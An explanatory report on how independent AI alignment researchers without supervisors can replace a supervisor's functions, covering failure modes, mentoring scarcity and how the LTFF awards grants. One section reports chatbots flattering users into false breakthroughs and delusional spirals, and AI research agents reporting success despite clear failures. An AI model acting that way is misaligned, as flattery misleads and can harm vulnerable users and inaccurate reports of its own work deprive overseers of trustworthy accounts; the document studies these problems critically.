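# Support structures for independent alignment researchers without formal supervisors

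## Who independent alignment researchers are and what a supervisor would do for them

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing it as the systems grow more capable. Some of the work is mathematical, such as trying to define what it means for a machine to have a goal. Much of it consists of experiments on the language models behind today's chatbots, to learn, for example, why a model flatters its user or behaves differently when it detects a test. Companies, universities and charities employ people to work on such questions, but other people work on them alone, at home or in borrowed office space.

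An independent researcher does research, full-time or part-time, outside any job or degree programme, usually on a personal grant or savings. From 2017 to 2026 a main source of such grants was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund. John Wentworth left a data science job in 2018 and got his first grant a year later. His *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* describes the arrangement as self-employment "and everything that goes with it", which includes having to work out what to do and why it would be useful to anyone. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which accompanied a $7.5 million grant to a fund called The Alignment Project, uses "independent" more loosely to mean research outside the companies that build the most capable models, so a professor with a large laboratory could qualify.

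Solo grantees differ from other researchers in having no supervisor, meaning a senior person with a standing duty to guide, check and if necessary stop someone else's research. A doctoral student is entitled to one. An employee of an AI laboratory has a manager, and often an agenda already set by someone higher up. A fellow on a mentored programme has a supervisor for a fixed term. MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors in Berkeley and London, is the most relevant of these programmes because many of its fellows later seek individual grants. According to MATS's *Winter 2026* programme page, fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks and can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. Most also see a research manager weekly, and they traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their results at the end. Each project in the Anthropic stream of MATS's *Autumn 2026*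 programme has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions on its milestones.

The line between supervised and independent researchers is not sharp. MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, during which they keep a mentor but MATS expects them to work with high autonomy. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) described starting full-time alignment work on Wentworth's research programme in January 2026, as an independent researcher waiting to hear about a grant. Understanding his work was her full-time job, but explaining it was a side activity for him, and a few hours of explanation gave her about a week of material. Wentworth is her advisor, meaning a senior researcher who gives occasional guidance without authority over the work or responsibility for it.

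### Why people work this way

Marius Hobbhahn did independent research alongside his doctorate for about a year, then took a break from the doctorate to do it full-time. His *Some advice on independent research* gives several situations in which independent research makes sense. Sometimes no organisation pursues the agenda a person believes in (his example is Wentworth), or there are more capable applicants than posts. Other people want to work part-time or live in a particular place. One commenter on the post had become independent because he didn't want to move to another city and few organisations would hire remotely. Some people want the freedom for its own sake. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher*, an account of two months on an LTFF grant, describes choosing one's own work every day as "truly living the dream", but is equally frank about the drawbacks.

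These reasons don't all call for the same support. Someone with an unfashionable agenda and ten years of experience may want little more than a salary and a few critics. Someone who went solo because nobody hired them probably lacks the skills a supervisor would have taught, which is the source of what Hobbhahn calls a perceived paradox about independent research. He also found that many people who asked him for advice on independent research really wanted upskilling, meaning funded time to learn or replicate known work rather than produce new results. Someone replicating a study can check their results against the published ones, which isn't possible with new results.

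### How much supervision students really get

Any comparison between grantees and doctoral students should account for how little supervision many students get. In a Nature (2025) survey of more than 3,700 doctoral students around the world, about half said their supervisor spent less than an hour a week with them. Of that half, 69% were at least moderately satisfied with their doctorate, compared with about 82% of those who got more time. The gap is modest, and it measures satisfaction, not research quality. It may also exist partly because students whose projects are going well find it easier to get meetings.

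Supervisors report slightly more supervision than students do. Gower, Clegg and Cleaver (2024), in *UK Research Supervision Survey 2024 Report*, gathered 5,174 responses from people at 141 institutions. According to Times Higher Education's *PhD supervision ‘undervalued’ by UK universities*, main supervisors spent an average of about 60 hours a year on each student, and second supervisors 25. Sixty hours is a little over an hour a week, yet 61% of the British students in the Nature survey reported less than an hour. Supervisors may be counting time they spend reading drafts on their own, and an average doesn't show how many students get much less.

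An independent researcher needs to replace only about an hour a week of a senior person's attention. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave, who did a doctorate himself, Ortega and McGowan put the minimum most people need at an hour every other week, and think that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. This minimum is a judgement from experience, and nobody has tested it.

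### Six functions of supervision

Supervisors do more than give advice. Taylor's *Good Supervisory Practice Framework*, published by the UK Council for Graduate Education, sets out ten criteria of good supervision for every discipline. Several concern the supervisor's conduct, such as recruiting fairly and getting on with co-supervisors. The rest cover support for the project, feedback on writing, keeping the work on schedule, personal and career development, completion, and getting results in front of other researchers. For someone outside a degree programme, it is more useful to divide the job into six functions: choosing a problem, correcting errors, deciding when to stop, holding the researcher to deadlines, providing contacts and credentials, and handling administration and morale.

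A hypothetical example shows the difference a supervisor makes in an ordinary week. A doctoral student, who has a supervisor, and a solo grantee, who doesn't, are both in the third month of the same project. Each is trying to predict from a language model's internal activity when the model is about to agree with a user who is wrong.

Supervisors help students choose which problems to work on. A supervisor who has seen another group try an idea and fail can explain why in ten minutes. A grantee choosing between ideas without that advice may pick the one that looks more exciting. Gleave and his co-authors estimate that testing an idea can easily take six months, whereas an experienced mentor has an immediate sense of its promise. At that rate, a student who proposes an idea every week gets about 25 assessments in the time a grantee takes to test one idea. A commenter on *So you want to contribute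 to AI governance research*, who works independently on AI governance, had prepared a project before finding that another paper had overtaken it. The commenter wrote that without mentorship it was "genuinely hard to assess whether I am working on the right question".

**Correcting errors.** By Tuesday both have a striking result, with the prediction right nine times out of ten. The student's supervisor asks whether the questions with a mistaken user happen to be longer than the others. They are, so the method has been detecting length. The grantee starts writing up the result. In the discussion under Gleave and colleagues' post, a defender of the PhD listed basic habits that it teaches, such as comparing against a simple baseline, repeating a run with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. The commenter found these "remarkably often missing" from the work of people in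 AI safety who had neither done a doctorate nor had close mentoring. That is an impression, but a second person can easily catch this kind of error, and they needn't be senior. *What is it like doing AI safety work*, a set of interviews with ten researchers, includes Wentworth's account of working with David Lorell, who would ask for clarifications and examples while Wentworth did mathematics at a whiteboard. After about a month, Wentworth estimated a two- to fivefold gain in his theoretical work.

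**Deciding when to stop.** When the student wants another month to rescue the method, her supervisor tells her to drop it. Hobbhahn singles this out as a decision supervisors help with and solo researchers must make for themselves, and he thinks people tend to abandon failing projects too late. The grantee has promised this project to a funder, has told friends about it, and is the only person who could end it. Supervisors aren't neutral either. A professor who needs a publication may keep a dull project alive, and Taylor's criteria favour completing the degree on time. But the supervisor hasn't spent three months of evenings on the code, so may find it easier to give the project up.

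**Holding to deadlines.** A student who has to present at Thursday's lab meeting will spend Wednesday night making the graphs she has been putting off. Ethan Perez said in an interview that as a doctoral student he met his advisor every week, first to choose among research directions and then, during one to six months of implementation, to decide which to continue. A grantee without a supervisor has no fixed date until the grant ends. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* says that "no one is telling you what to work on" or whether you have done enough for the day. It reports that a desk in a shared office helped, and that shared projects probably would too, because nobody wants to look lazy in front of a collaborator.

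**Giving contacts and credentials.** A supervisor can forward a student's draft to a colleague at another university, who replies because the supervisor sent it. Supervisors also have a selfish reason to help, since departments judge professors partly by what becomes of their students. An independent researcher on a grant has to write to the same colleague without an introduction. The student also finishes with a degree and a letter of recommendation, whereas Hobbhahn writes that in independent research you get nothing by default and "basically have to make the certificate yourself".

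**Handling administration and morale.** A university pays its students, renews their software licences and reminds them to take holidays, while independent grantees fill in their own tax forms and may wonder whether a day off would misuse charitable money. The researcher who ran the two-month trial felt that guilt, and signed up to deliver food to cover the rent after failing to win a follow-on grant. In an online discussion, *As an independent researcher, what are the biggest …*, one participant named working alone as the largest difficulty, ahead of funding, and also missed having proofreading, graphic design and an institution to promote the work.

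Supervised students may be worse off on this last function. About 43% of Nature's respondents had experienced discrimination or harassment, most often bullying or general mistreatment, and in around four in ten bullying cases the student named the supervisor as the bully. A grantee can leave a bad advisor without losing a degree, but Gleave's impression is that mental health among independent researchers might be as bad as in doctoral programmes.

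### Why the gap matters more in alignment

Alignment researchers disagree about what would count as progress, so someone working alone can't tell whether their work is succeeding as easily as a mathematician can have a proof checked or a programmer can see whether a program runs. Wentworth calls the field preparadigmatic, meaning that it lacks both answers and agreed ways of framing the questions. Contrary to Gleave, he argues that independence is an advantage, because if the existing frames are inadequate, the field needs people who don't rely on senior researchers' strategies.

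Both views can be right, because they concern different functions of a supervisor. When experienced people disagree about which problems matter, a mentor's quick verdict on a new agenda is weak evidence, and a strong-willed mentor could talk a researcher out of a good idea. But a critic from any school of thought would spot that the invented project above confuses length with flattery. Gleave concedes that a PhD trains people to predict whether a project will work but does little to teach them whether the result would matter for safety.

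The second difficulty is slow feedback. Neel Nanda, who mentors researchers in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), writes in *My Research Process* that an experiment may return a result within hours or days, but it can take months or years to learn whether the problem was a good choice. He calls the judgement behind such choices research taste, and thinks it can be learned, but only slowly, because each researcher sees so few outcomes. He describes a mentor as "perhaps the biggest accelerator", since a mentor passes on conclusions from projects the learner never had to run. Working alone is therefore least of a disadvantage where experiments are quick. Gleave makes the same exception for mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations, and expects the disadvantage to be much greater in areas with long projects or no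 empirical test.

Senior researchers who can supervise are also scarce. John Teichman's 2026 report for MATS, based on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, found that this shortage was a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations respond by choosing people who need hardly any supervision. To identify them, they rely mainly on having worked with a candidate directly, or on the word of a trusted colleague who has. Some also found three-month fellowships too short to tell an independent researcher from one who performs well under close direction. As a result, the grantees who most need a supervisor are the least likely to be hired by anyone who could provide one, and working alone gives them few chances to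 earn the reference that would change this.

The review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (May 2026) reaches the same diagnosis and estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If 2,000 of them wanted Gleave's minimum of an hour every other week for the following year, they would need about 52,000 hours of senior time. At four hours a week per mentor, that would take 250 mentors, not counting those needed for doctoral students and existing grantees.

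The two documents support each other less than they appear to. Teichman describes his as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and MATS, which chose the organisations, runs a mentoring programme and raises money for it. The review relies heavily on MATS material, as its author says, though it also cites research by BlueDot, a training organisation. Neither document estimates how many senior people are missing. Still, the employers interviewed were describing a constraint on their own hiring and had little reason to invent it.

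With so little senior time to go round, a grantee has to assemble replacements from several places. These are the candidates for each function.

| Function | Substitutes that might supply it |
|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | A funder's review of the proposal; an advisor; forum comments on a written plan |
| Correcting errors | An advisor; peers who read drafts and code; public comments on results |
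| Deciding when to stop | A funder's decision on renewal; an advisor; stopping rules written in advance |
| Holding to deadlines | Progress reports to a funder; an accountability group, whose members report to each other on their goals; a shared office |
| Giving contacts and credentials | An advisor willing to act as a reference; a shared office; a public record of posts |
| Handling administration and morale | A fiscal sponsor, meaning a charity that receives and administers the grant; a shared office; a peer group |

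## How research goes wrong over long periods without a supervisor

Nearly all the evidence on how solo alignment research fails comes from people who tried it and wrote about it afterwards. Nobody has followed a group of grantees and counted their mistakes, so these accounts show how a failure unfolds but not how common it is.

The fullest account is *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), by a software developer who posts as rmoehn. He spent four years in Kagoshima, a city in southern Japan, trying to become an alignment researcher. For the first year he was a research student at the local university, and after that he worked mostly by himself. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, paid for nine months of it. When that money ran out, the LTFF and another fund rejected his applications, and he decided to go back to software. He blames only himself. He kept adding corrections to the post for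 more than a year, so it also records how his diagnosis changed.

### Problems nobody needs solved, and problems already solved

People often pick a useless problem because they want something from the project other than its result. In 2017 rmoehn began programming a known planning algorithm "in order to compel BERI to hire me" (the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports safety research). That may be a reasonable way to look for a job, but he chose the project without regard to whether any alignment researcher needed the program. A supervisor would probably have asked who was going to use it. Someone working alone can ask the same question, and should worry if they can't name a person who would do anything differently if the project succeeded. rmoehn never stopped worrying about this. He could tell whether software worked, but research left him "full of doubt whether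 what I'm doing is useful".

Rediscovery has a simpler cause, which is that newcomers don't know what has already been done. The first commenter on Hobbhahn's *Some advice on independent research* had set out to do something entirely original, but didn't know enough to tell what was original or to guess which parts would be hard. The commenter learned from the attempt, but was discouraged enough to put off further work for a long time. Unlike someone doing a deliberate replication, a researcher who repeats known work by accident doesn't know there are published results to check against. A researcher who can't say what the closest existing paper left undone may be repeating it.

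Even a researcher who knows the literature can find that another group has done similar work first. *my ai safety independent research engineer path so far* warns that a project may be out of date within weeks because a group at Google or OpenAI has run similar experiments, so it recommends small, feasible projects. A supervisor can't prevent this, but one with friends at those companies might hear about the competing work before it appears.

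AI models are so far unreliable judges of whether an idea is new, though asking one is a tempting shortcut. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed the research questions behind real papers and compared them with model-generated questions. AI judges consistently rated the generated questions as highly novel, but human experts disagreed. Many of the generated questions were narrow or stuck closely to the source material, which the judges often missed unless the researchers asked about it explicitly.

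The bias varies between systems. In *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI peer reviewers, one system called the contribution novel in 83% of its claims about novelty and another in 41%, compared with 62% for human reviewers. *PRISM* also points out that a search that finds nothing similar counts as support for "this is new", but "this is not new" needs a specific earlier paper. A weak search therefore tends to lead people, as well as AI systems, to conclude that an idea is new. A chatbot is useful here for finding the title of an earlier paper, because the researcher can read it.

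### Private vocabulary and untested assumptions

Someone who works alone for months has to invent names for things, and nobody interrupts to ask what the names mean. After a while the researcher can't explain the idea without them. A user of LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, describes where this can lead. Commenting on the September 2025 post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, eggsyntax says that the failed theories they had read often made descriptive claims in terms too imprecise to yield any prediction. An outsider can't find a mistake in a theory like that, so nobody corrects it.

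It is a bad sign if a patient reader can't restate a researcher's claim in ordinary words or say what would count against it. Unfamiliar words are weaker evidence of a bad idea, particularly in a preparadigmatic field, and so is silence from experts, who ignore plenty of good work by strangers. Talking to people may be enough to fix the problem. *retrospective 12 sic months since miri* describes a researcher who arrived in January at ARENA, a machine learning course in London, with several half-formed ideas. Explaining the intuitions behind them to other participants sometimes produced a clearer version in mid-conversation, and within about two weeks the ideas had become a research project.

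An early assumption does more damage the longer it goes untested, because later work depends on it. *I'm leaving AI alignment* gives an example involving strategy rather than science. From the beginning, rmoehn assumed that the way into the field was to produce public results and get hired. In 2020 he called this probably his biggest strategic mistake, and thought he would have produced results much faster in 2019 if he had spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning. In the comments he added that a mentor in early 2016 should have noticed the missing foundation and told him to study whatever he liked for a year or two. A conversation with an experienced researcher might have revealed the mistake to him, though no experiment would have.

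In technical work, the warning sign is a series of experiments that would all be worthless if one belief were false, but that never test it. The untested belief may also come from other people. *lessons from my time in effective altruism* describes how its writer took several arguments about AI safety for granted before entering the field, without analysing them enough to notice problems. The writer now thinks those arguments are false.

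### Reading too long, shrinking the project, failing to stop

Some beginners want to understand all the existing work on a topic before starting their own, or feel obliged to finish every paper they open. Hobbhahn thinks it is often more effective to alternate messily between skimming papers and doing research. Reading is comfortable because the researcher can't fail at it, and a solo researcher has no supervisor waiting for a draft. The reading has probably gone on too long if the list keeps growing and the researcher still hasn't written down a question of their own.

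rmoehn's experience complicates this advice, since he regretted studying too little. But he had also learned the basics of machine learning three times, and on leaving the field he worried about forgetting them for the third time. He had studied the material without using it for long enough to retain it. By December 2020 he had changed his mind about the cause. Learning through projects might have been fine, he now thought, if he had done them all in one area instead of jumping around and starting from scratch each time. If the diagnosis can shift that much in nine months of hindsight, a researcher in the middle of a grant has little chance of making it alone.

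Hobbhahn's most useful contribution is his description of the "default path" of an ordinary grant. An enthusiastic newcomer has an idea and writes a proposal. It looks plausible to someone with general knowledge of alignment, and the funder approves it. After some early progress, the researcher hits larger obstacles than expected and narrows the project to get around them. The smaller version is still too ambitious, so the researcher picks one subquestion and makes some progress on it. By then the grant is nearly over. The researcher publishes the unfinished work, receives kind comments for the effort, feels dissatisfied and moves on to something else.

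Hobbhahn presents this as a guess about the typical case, not a description of a particular person. It is convincing because each step is sensible on its own. Supervised students also cut their projects down, but a supervisor can ask whether what remains is worth doing compared with starting something else in the time left. When nobody asks, the researcher publishes whatever can be finished in time. The second cut is a reason for suspicion, particularly if the only argument for the smaller question is that it avoids the obstacle.

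Part of rmoehn's last funded period looks similar. Between June 2019 and February 2020, he read introductory sequences on a forum, wrote up 23 possible research projects and chose one. He then analysed it, relearned machine learning, adapted existing code and ran experiments. The results weren't obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue.

A researcher can also continue a project too long because of the time and effort already put into it. Hobbhahn borrows a test from grant-making and asks how likely further exploration is to change the final decision. He often finds that a project wouldn't seem worth doing even if it succeeded, and drops it. A researcher whose best argument for another month is the three months already spent should apply this test immediately.

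Some solo researchers drop projects quickly, sometimes too quickly. rmoehn changed projects too readily but kept to an overall plan for four years although it wasn't working, so he needed someone to tell him to continue with the projects and drop the plan. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) is a more encouraging example. Its author, who was learning AI safety on a sabbatical, abandoned several projects quickly and published those that still had something worth reporting, even where the results were negative. Other projects from the same period worked out. Someone on sabbatical may find it easier to announce failures than a grantee who needs a renewal.

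### Isolation and lost motivation

Living in Kagoshima, rmoehn didn't run into alignment researchers in daily life. He could have travelled to summer schools and conferences to make up for this, but he missed the best opportunities and felt he lacked the time and money for the others. He also dawdled, which he noticed only at the end of 2019. He had it under control early in 2020, but by then the funding was gone. His hours had been a measurable sign of trouble all along, but only he was in a position to see it. When asked what would have helped, he described a patient mentor with time for a weekly video call, who would set the structure of the relationship because he wouldn't have known what structure was good.

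The researcher who took the ARENA course reports the opposite experience. Surrounded by other participants, they easily worked days of ten hours or more, enjoyed it, and found the environment excellent for their mental health. The course was short and in a new city, so novelty may explain some of the effect.

An organiser of support for people in AI safety in Australia and New Zealand interviewed 35 of them for about an hour each, turned their complaints into a list of obstacles, and asked people to rate each one from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The breakdown by career stage covers 37 respondents, of whom 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. Lack of mentorship averaged 3.03, second to the lack of well-paid local jobs at 3.11. Among the 21 people on technical paths, lack of mentorship ranked first, at 3.30.

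Of the 36 survey respondents who answered the question about loneliness, 14 often or always felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career, and another 12 sometimes did. Half of the 36 often or always experienced low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure. The organiser, who has no training in social science or statistics, warned readers to expect errors. The survey didn't separate independent researchers from employees or students, and it had no comparison group, so it can't show that working alone caused the loneliness. The respondents also live far from Berkeley and London, which probably affected the results.

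### False breakthroughs encouraged by chatbots

An isolated researcher can now get a second opinion from a chatbot at any hour, and it is likely to be favourable. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* addresses people who wrongly believe they have made an important discovery with a chatbot's help. Typically, the conversation is long or the chatbot has memory switched on, the idea combines several fields and uses unusual terminology, and the person hasn't published peer-reviewed research in the area. The chatbot praises both the person and the idea, and may treat the person's doubts as evidence that they are right.

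Alignment is a common subject for such discoveries. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, posted on the same forum in July 2025, lists finding a new framework for AI alignment with ChatGPT, "often involving evolution or recursion", as a warning sign. It attributes the flattery to training. Developers adjust chatbots partly according to how people rate their replies, and the models are also very good at inferring what a user wants from small clues. A user who writes like a serious researcher close to success therefore gets replies like those of a great scientist's assistant in a film. The post argues that this enthusiasm is unrelated to the quality of the idea. Asking the chatbot to be brutally honest doesn't help much, because condemning every idea is as uninformative as praising every idea.

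The worst cases are much more serious than a wasted grant. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found signs of sycophancy, or flattering agreement, in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. One of the 19 moved from supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics to trying to found a church. The researchers sought out people who had been harmed, so the logs don't show what happens to a typical user. A grantee probably faces a greater risk of a milder version, such as spending four months on a framework that no one else can use, but nobody collects statistics on that.

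Delegating experiments to AI agents can also introduce the same optimism. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) recounts four attempts to have agents carry out research autonomously. The models consistently reported success despite clear failures. When writing up, a model would call its work the first paper ever in a domain, regardless of the results.

Newer models flatter users less, but the improvement is smaller than it first appears. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 harmed users to a range of models, and used another model to judge the new replies. Sycophancy rates ranged from 9.9% for a small Qwen model to 37.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 62.2% in the original conversations. But the researchers chose the excerpts because they contained harmful behaviour, which inflates the original figure. When they reran GPT-4o,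 the model behind most of the original replies, its rate was only 35.5%. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4's rate of about 21% with that figure. The older GPT-4 Turbo did about as well as GPT-5.4. The replay also left out memory from earlier conversations, so Moore and colleagues think it may understate the problem in real use.

A model that flatters users less can still judge their work badly. A research assistant working on *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noticed that GPT-5 consistently challenged a user's inaccurate claims, but often began with a short remark that seemed to endorse them. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but gave excessively discouraging or dismissive replies slightly more often. Such replies could lead a lone researcher to drop a good project.

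There is also good evidence that people can cope with flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants a series of decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away. They asked participants which way they were leaning, then let some of them consult a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen. It probably narrowed because the advice contained real information and people who are used to chatbots discount the praise. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, they found no trend towards more flattery over time.

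The decisions in that experiment were short, whereas a research project can expose someone to flattery for months. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can become convinced of something false by talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it, because the chatbot can still choose the ones that favour the user's idea. How far this applies to a grantee depends on whether they have other information about their work. The experiment's participants had a well-defined task, but someone with a new theory of alignment, no experiments and no readers has little besides the chatbot's opinion.

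As a quick first check, eggsyntax proposes that the researcher give a written summary to a different model with no memory of earlier conversations, without revealing whose idea it is, and decide beforehand how much weight to put on the answer. Taking the criticism back to the first chatbot is a mistake, because it will probably explain the criticism away. One commenter doubted that anyone capable of novel research would need such a warning. eggsyntax replied that models had already produced ideas that human judges in blind tests rated as highly as people's own, so some claimed breakthroughs could be real. Models have become far more capable since then, and a chatbot's involvement is no reason to dismiss a result. Another commenter offered a test that doesn't depend on how good the models are. People who claim an advance should know the state of the art in their field, or at least be close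 enough to find the paper they've missed and follow its references until they understand it.

### What waiting for a review costs

All these mistakes waste more time the longer they go unnoticed. A simple calculation can illustrate roughly how much difference the timing of reviews could make, but it can't measure that difference, because nobody knows how often alignment researchers make such mistakes.

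Suppose that wrong turns happen at random, at an average rate of r per week, and that all work after one is wasted until the next review. Reviews take place every T weeks, and a reviewer always notices the mistake and puts the project back on course. The probability of still being on course t weeks after a review is e^(−rt). Adding this up over the whole interval gives (1 − e^(−rT))/r useful weeks on average. Dividing by T gives the useful share of the time, and the rest is waste:

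wasted share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

| Time between reviews | Waste with a wrong turn every 8 weeks on average | Waste with one every 26 weeks on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 6% | 2% |
| 2 weeks | 12% | 4% |
| 4 weeks | 21% | 7% |
| 13 weeks | 51% | 21% |
| 26 weeks | 70% | 37% |

If a researcher takes a wrong turn every eight weeks on average, and the work after it is wasted until the next review, they lose about a week and a half of a six-month grant with weekly reviews, five and a half weeks with reviews every four weeks, and 18 weeks with a single review at the end. For short intervals, the fraction of time wasted is roughly rT/2, where r is the rate of wrong turns and T is the time between reviews, because a wrong turn happens on average halfway between reviews. Halving a short interval therefore roughly halves the waste.

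A weekly reviewer doesn't have to be very good. If the reviewer has an independent 50% chance of catching a given mistake each week, the long-run waste is about 16%, still less than with a perfect reviewer every four weeks. This estimate wouldn't hold for a friend who shares the researcher's blind spot, because that friend will miss the same mistake every week.

The model omits several things that would change the answer. Researchers notice many of their own mistakes, most easily when an experiment fails, so 70% is probably too pessimistic for experimental work and closer to the truth for theory. Work based on a mistake is rarely wasted entirely, since the researcher may keep the code, the skills or a publishable negative result. Mistakes also aren't spread evenly over a project, because a badly chosen problem is a mistake from the first day.

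Reviews also take time. If each one needs a day's preparation, going from fortnightly to weekly reviews uses another 10% of the working week and saves less than 6%. And the reviewer in the model never mistakes a good project for a bad one.

### Mistakes that supervisors cause

Real supervisors do make that mistake, most likely with unconventional projects. They judge what is promising by past work, and a student who needs a reference has good reason to go along with them. If ten students accept the same fashionable problem from the same professor, more frequent meetings won't help, because the professor shares the assumption that needs checking. Ten researchers working alone might at least make different mistakes. Wentworth's case for independence is strongest on this point.

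Accounts from researchers inside institutions give this some support. *Looking back on my alignment PhD* opens its list of mistakes with being distracted by social dynamics and concentrating on catching up to other thinkers. In *lessons from my time in effective altruism*, a researcher who spent two years on DeepMind's safety team recalls assuming that the field would make much more sense from the inside, but it didn't, and many questions still seemed unresolved. Neither account blames a supervisor, but both suggest that experienced colleagues don't reliably protect a researcher from following the crowd or building on weak foundations.

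The objection applies mainly to the choice of problem and the assumptions behind it. Even a conventional supervisor can recognise a known result, ask what an invented word means, or notice that a student has stopped turning up.

Working alone doesn't guarantee originality. The Biologist's *AI won’t fix a broken system* reports on a study of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%. An independent researcher who relies on the same tools may drift towards the same topics. Researchers can also follow fashion without using these tools. rmoehn, in Kagoshima, was already interested in type systems and the theory of programming languages, but he worked on machine learning because it seemed more relevant to alignment. Nobody made him do this, and he later thought his own subject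 might have been the better choice.

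## How grants to individuals are awarded, renewed and checked

Before an independent researcher gets a grant, at least one outsider has to read the plan and decide whether to fund it. A funder can therefore do part of a supervisor's job, such as questioning the choice of problem or ending the project by refusing more money. The LTFF's managers wrote about their decisions in some detail, so we can see how much of this they had time to do.

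### One application, one reader

In February 2023 the LTFF gave Joseph Bloom $50,000 for six months of research on decision transformers, AI systems that choose actions in much the way a language model chooses words. He was looking for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. The grant report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes notes by Thomas Larsen, the manager who assessed him. Larsen thought Bloom's first results were solid and the topic neglected, and a reference had placed Bloom among the top three participants in ARENA, the machine learning course. Larsen encouraged him to apply for jobs at safety organisations, because he thought people were generally more productive there than on their own. But the jobs were competitive, and a grant seemed to Larsen a great use of the money if nobody hired Bloom.

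A supervisor might have given the same advice, and Bloom got it before the first payment. The fund's procedure allowed this kind of exchange but didn't require it. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), one manager took charge of each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the application if the average cleared a threshold. Bergal, the fund's chair, explained in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that in practice most applications had a single reader and a second look from her.

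Applications used to have more readers. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, the managers chose 21 grantees by voting independently and then discussing the applications until they agreed. Bergal thought that the fund had since turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine". If a plan has a flaw outside one reader's specialism, the applicant is more likely to hear about it when a group reviews the application.

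Managers also recommended grants for research they didn't necessarily believe in. Oliver Habryka, another manager, recommended $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's work although he disagreed strongly with most of the directions Turner had chosen. He thought Turner did high-quality work within them, and had found more of interest there than he expected. For Vanessa Kosoy, who develops a mathematical theory of learning agents, Habryka relied on references and on her comments in online discussions. He had engaged little with the theory and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him simply. These may well have been good decisions, and Wentworth's argument that the field needs unconventional thinkers supports funding people the funder disagrees with. But a grantee can't take the money as confirmation that the problem is a good one, because the funder may disagree with the research direction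 or may not have assessed it closely.

References matter more when the person assessing an application can't judge the work, which puts people who work alone at a disadvantage. A former LTFF manager, commenting on Bergal's reflections, wrote that managers short of time relied heavily on personal networks, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to succeed. In the discussion under *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, one applicant guessed that people who are active online may be more isolated than average and so lack references, but didn't expect the effect to be large. Nobody has published success rates for applicants with and without references, which would show how much references affect the outcome.

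### Two or three hours each

The LTFF received 211 applications in 2020 and funded 34 of them, for about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263, for about $9.1 million. Applications roughly quadrupled, and the number of grants went up almost eightfold. Part of the increase came from letting people apply at any time instead of in three rounds a year, a change Bergal had pushed for.

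The managers who read these applications had other jobs and generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week for the fund. The fund asked for at least five, but Bergal said people often did less. In mid-2023 the fund had nine managers, five of them temporary. If all nine worked five hours a week for 52 weeks, they would have 2,340 hours a year, or about 2.7 hours for each of the 878 applications. At three hours a week they would have 1.6 hours per application, and at ten they would have 5.3. These are estimates, since the fund didn't publish timesheets.

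The average includes desk rejections, which are applications turned down without a full assessment. The fund's acceptance rates with and without them imply that it rejected about a quarter of applications this way. If those took almost no time, the rest got about three and a half hours each for reading the proposal, looking at past work, writing to references, settling the budget and replying. That might be enough time to recognise a known result or a badly confused idea, but not to check an argument or rerun an experiment.

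Other small funders have the same difficulty. The blog *Astral Codex Ten* runs a grants programme that received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists not having time to evaluate applications deeply enough as one reason for turning down good ideas. It also mentions that a few applicants had "LLM psychosis", so funders are among the few outsiders who see the false breakthroughs that chatbots encourage.

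Following up on grants would have taken far more time than choosing them. The table compares the 2,340 hours spent choosing grants with the time needed to talk to all 263 grantees, assuming each had a six-month grant.

| Contact with each grantee | Hours needed | Share of all managers' time |
|---|---|---|
| One hour-long call at the midpoint | 263 | 11% |
| An hour a month | 1,578 | 67% |
| An hour every other week | 3,419 | 146% |

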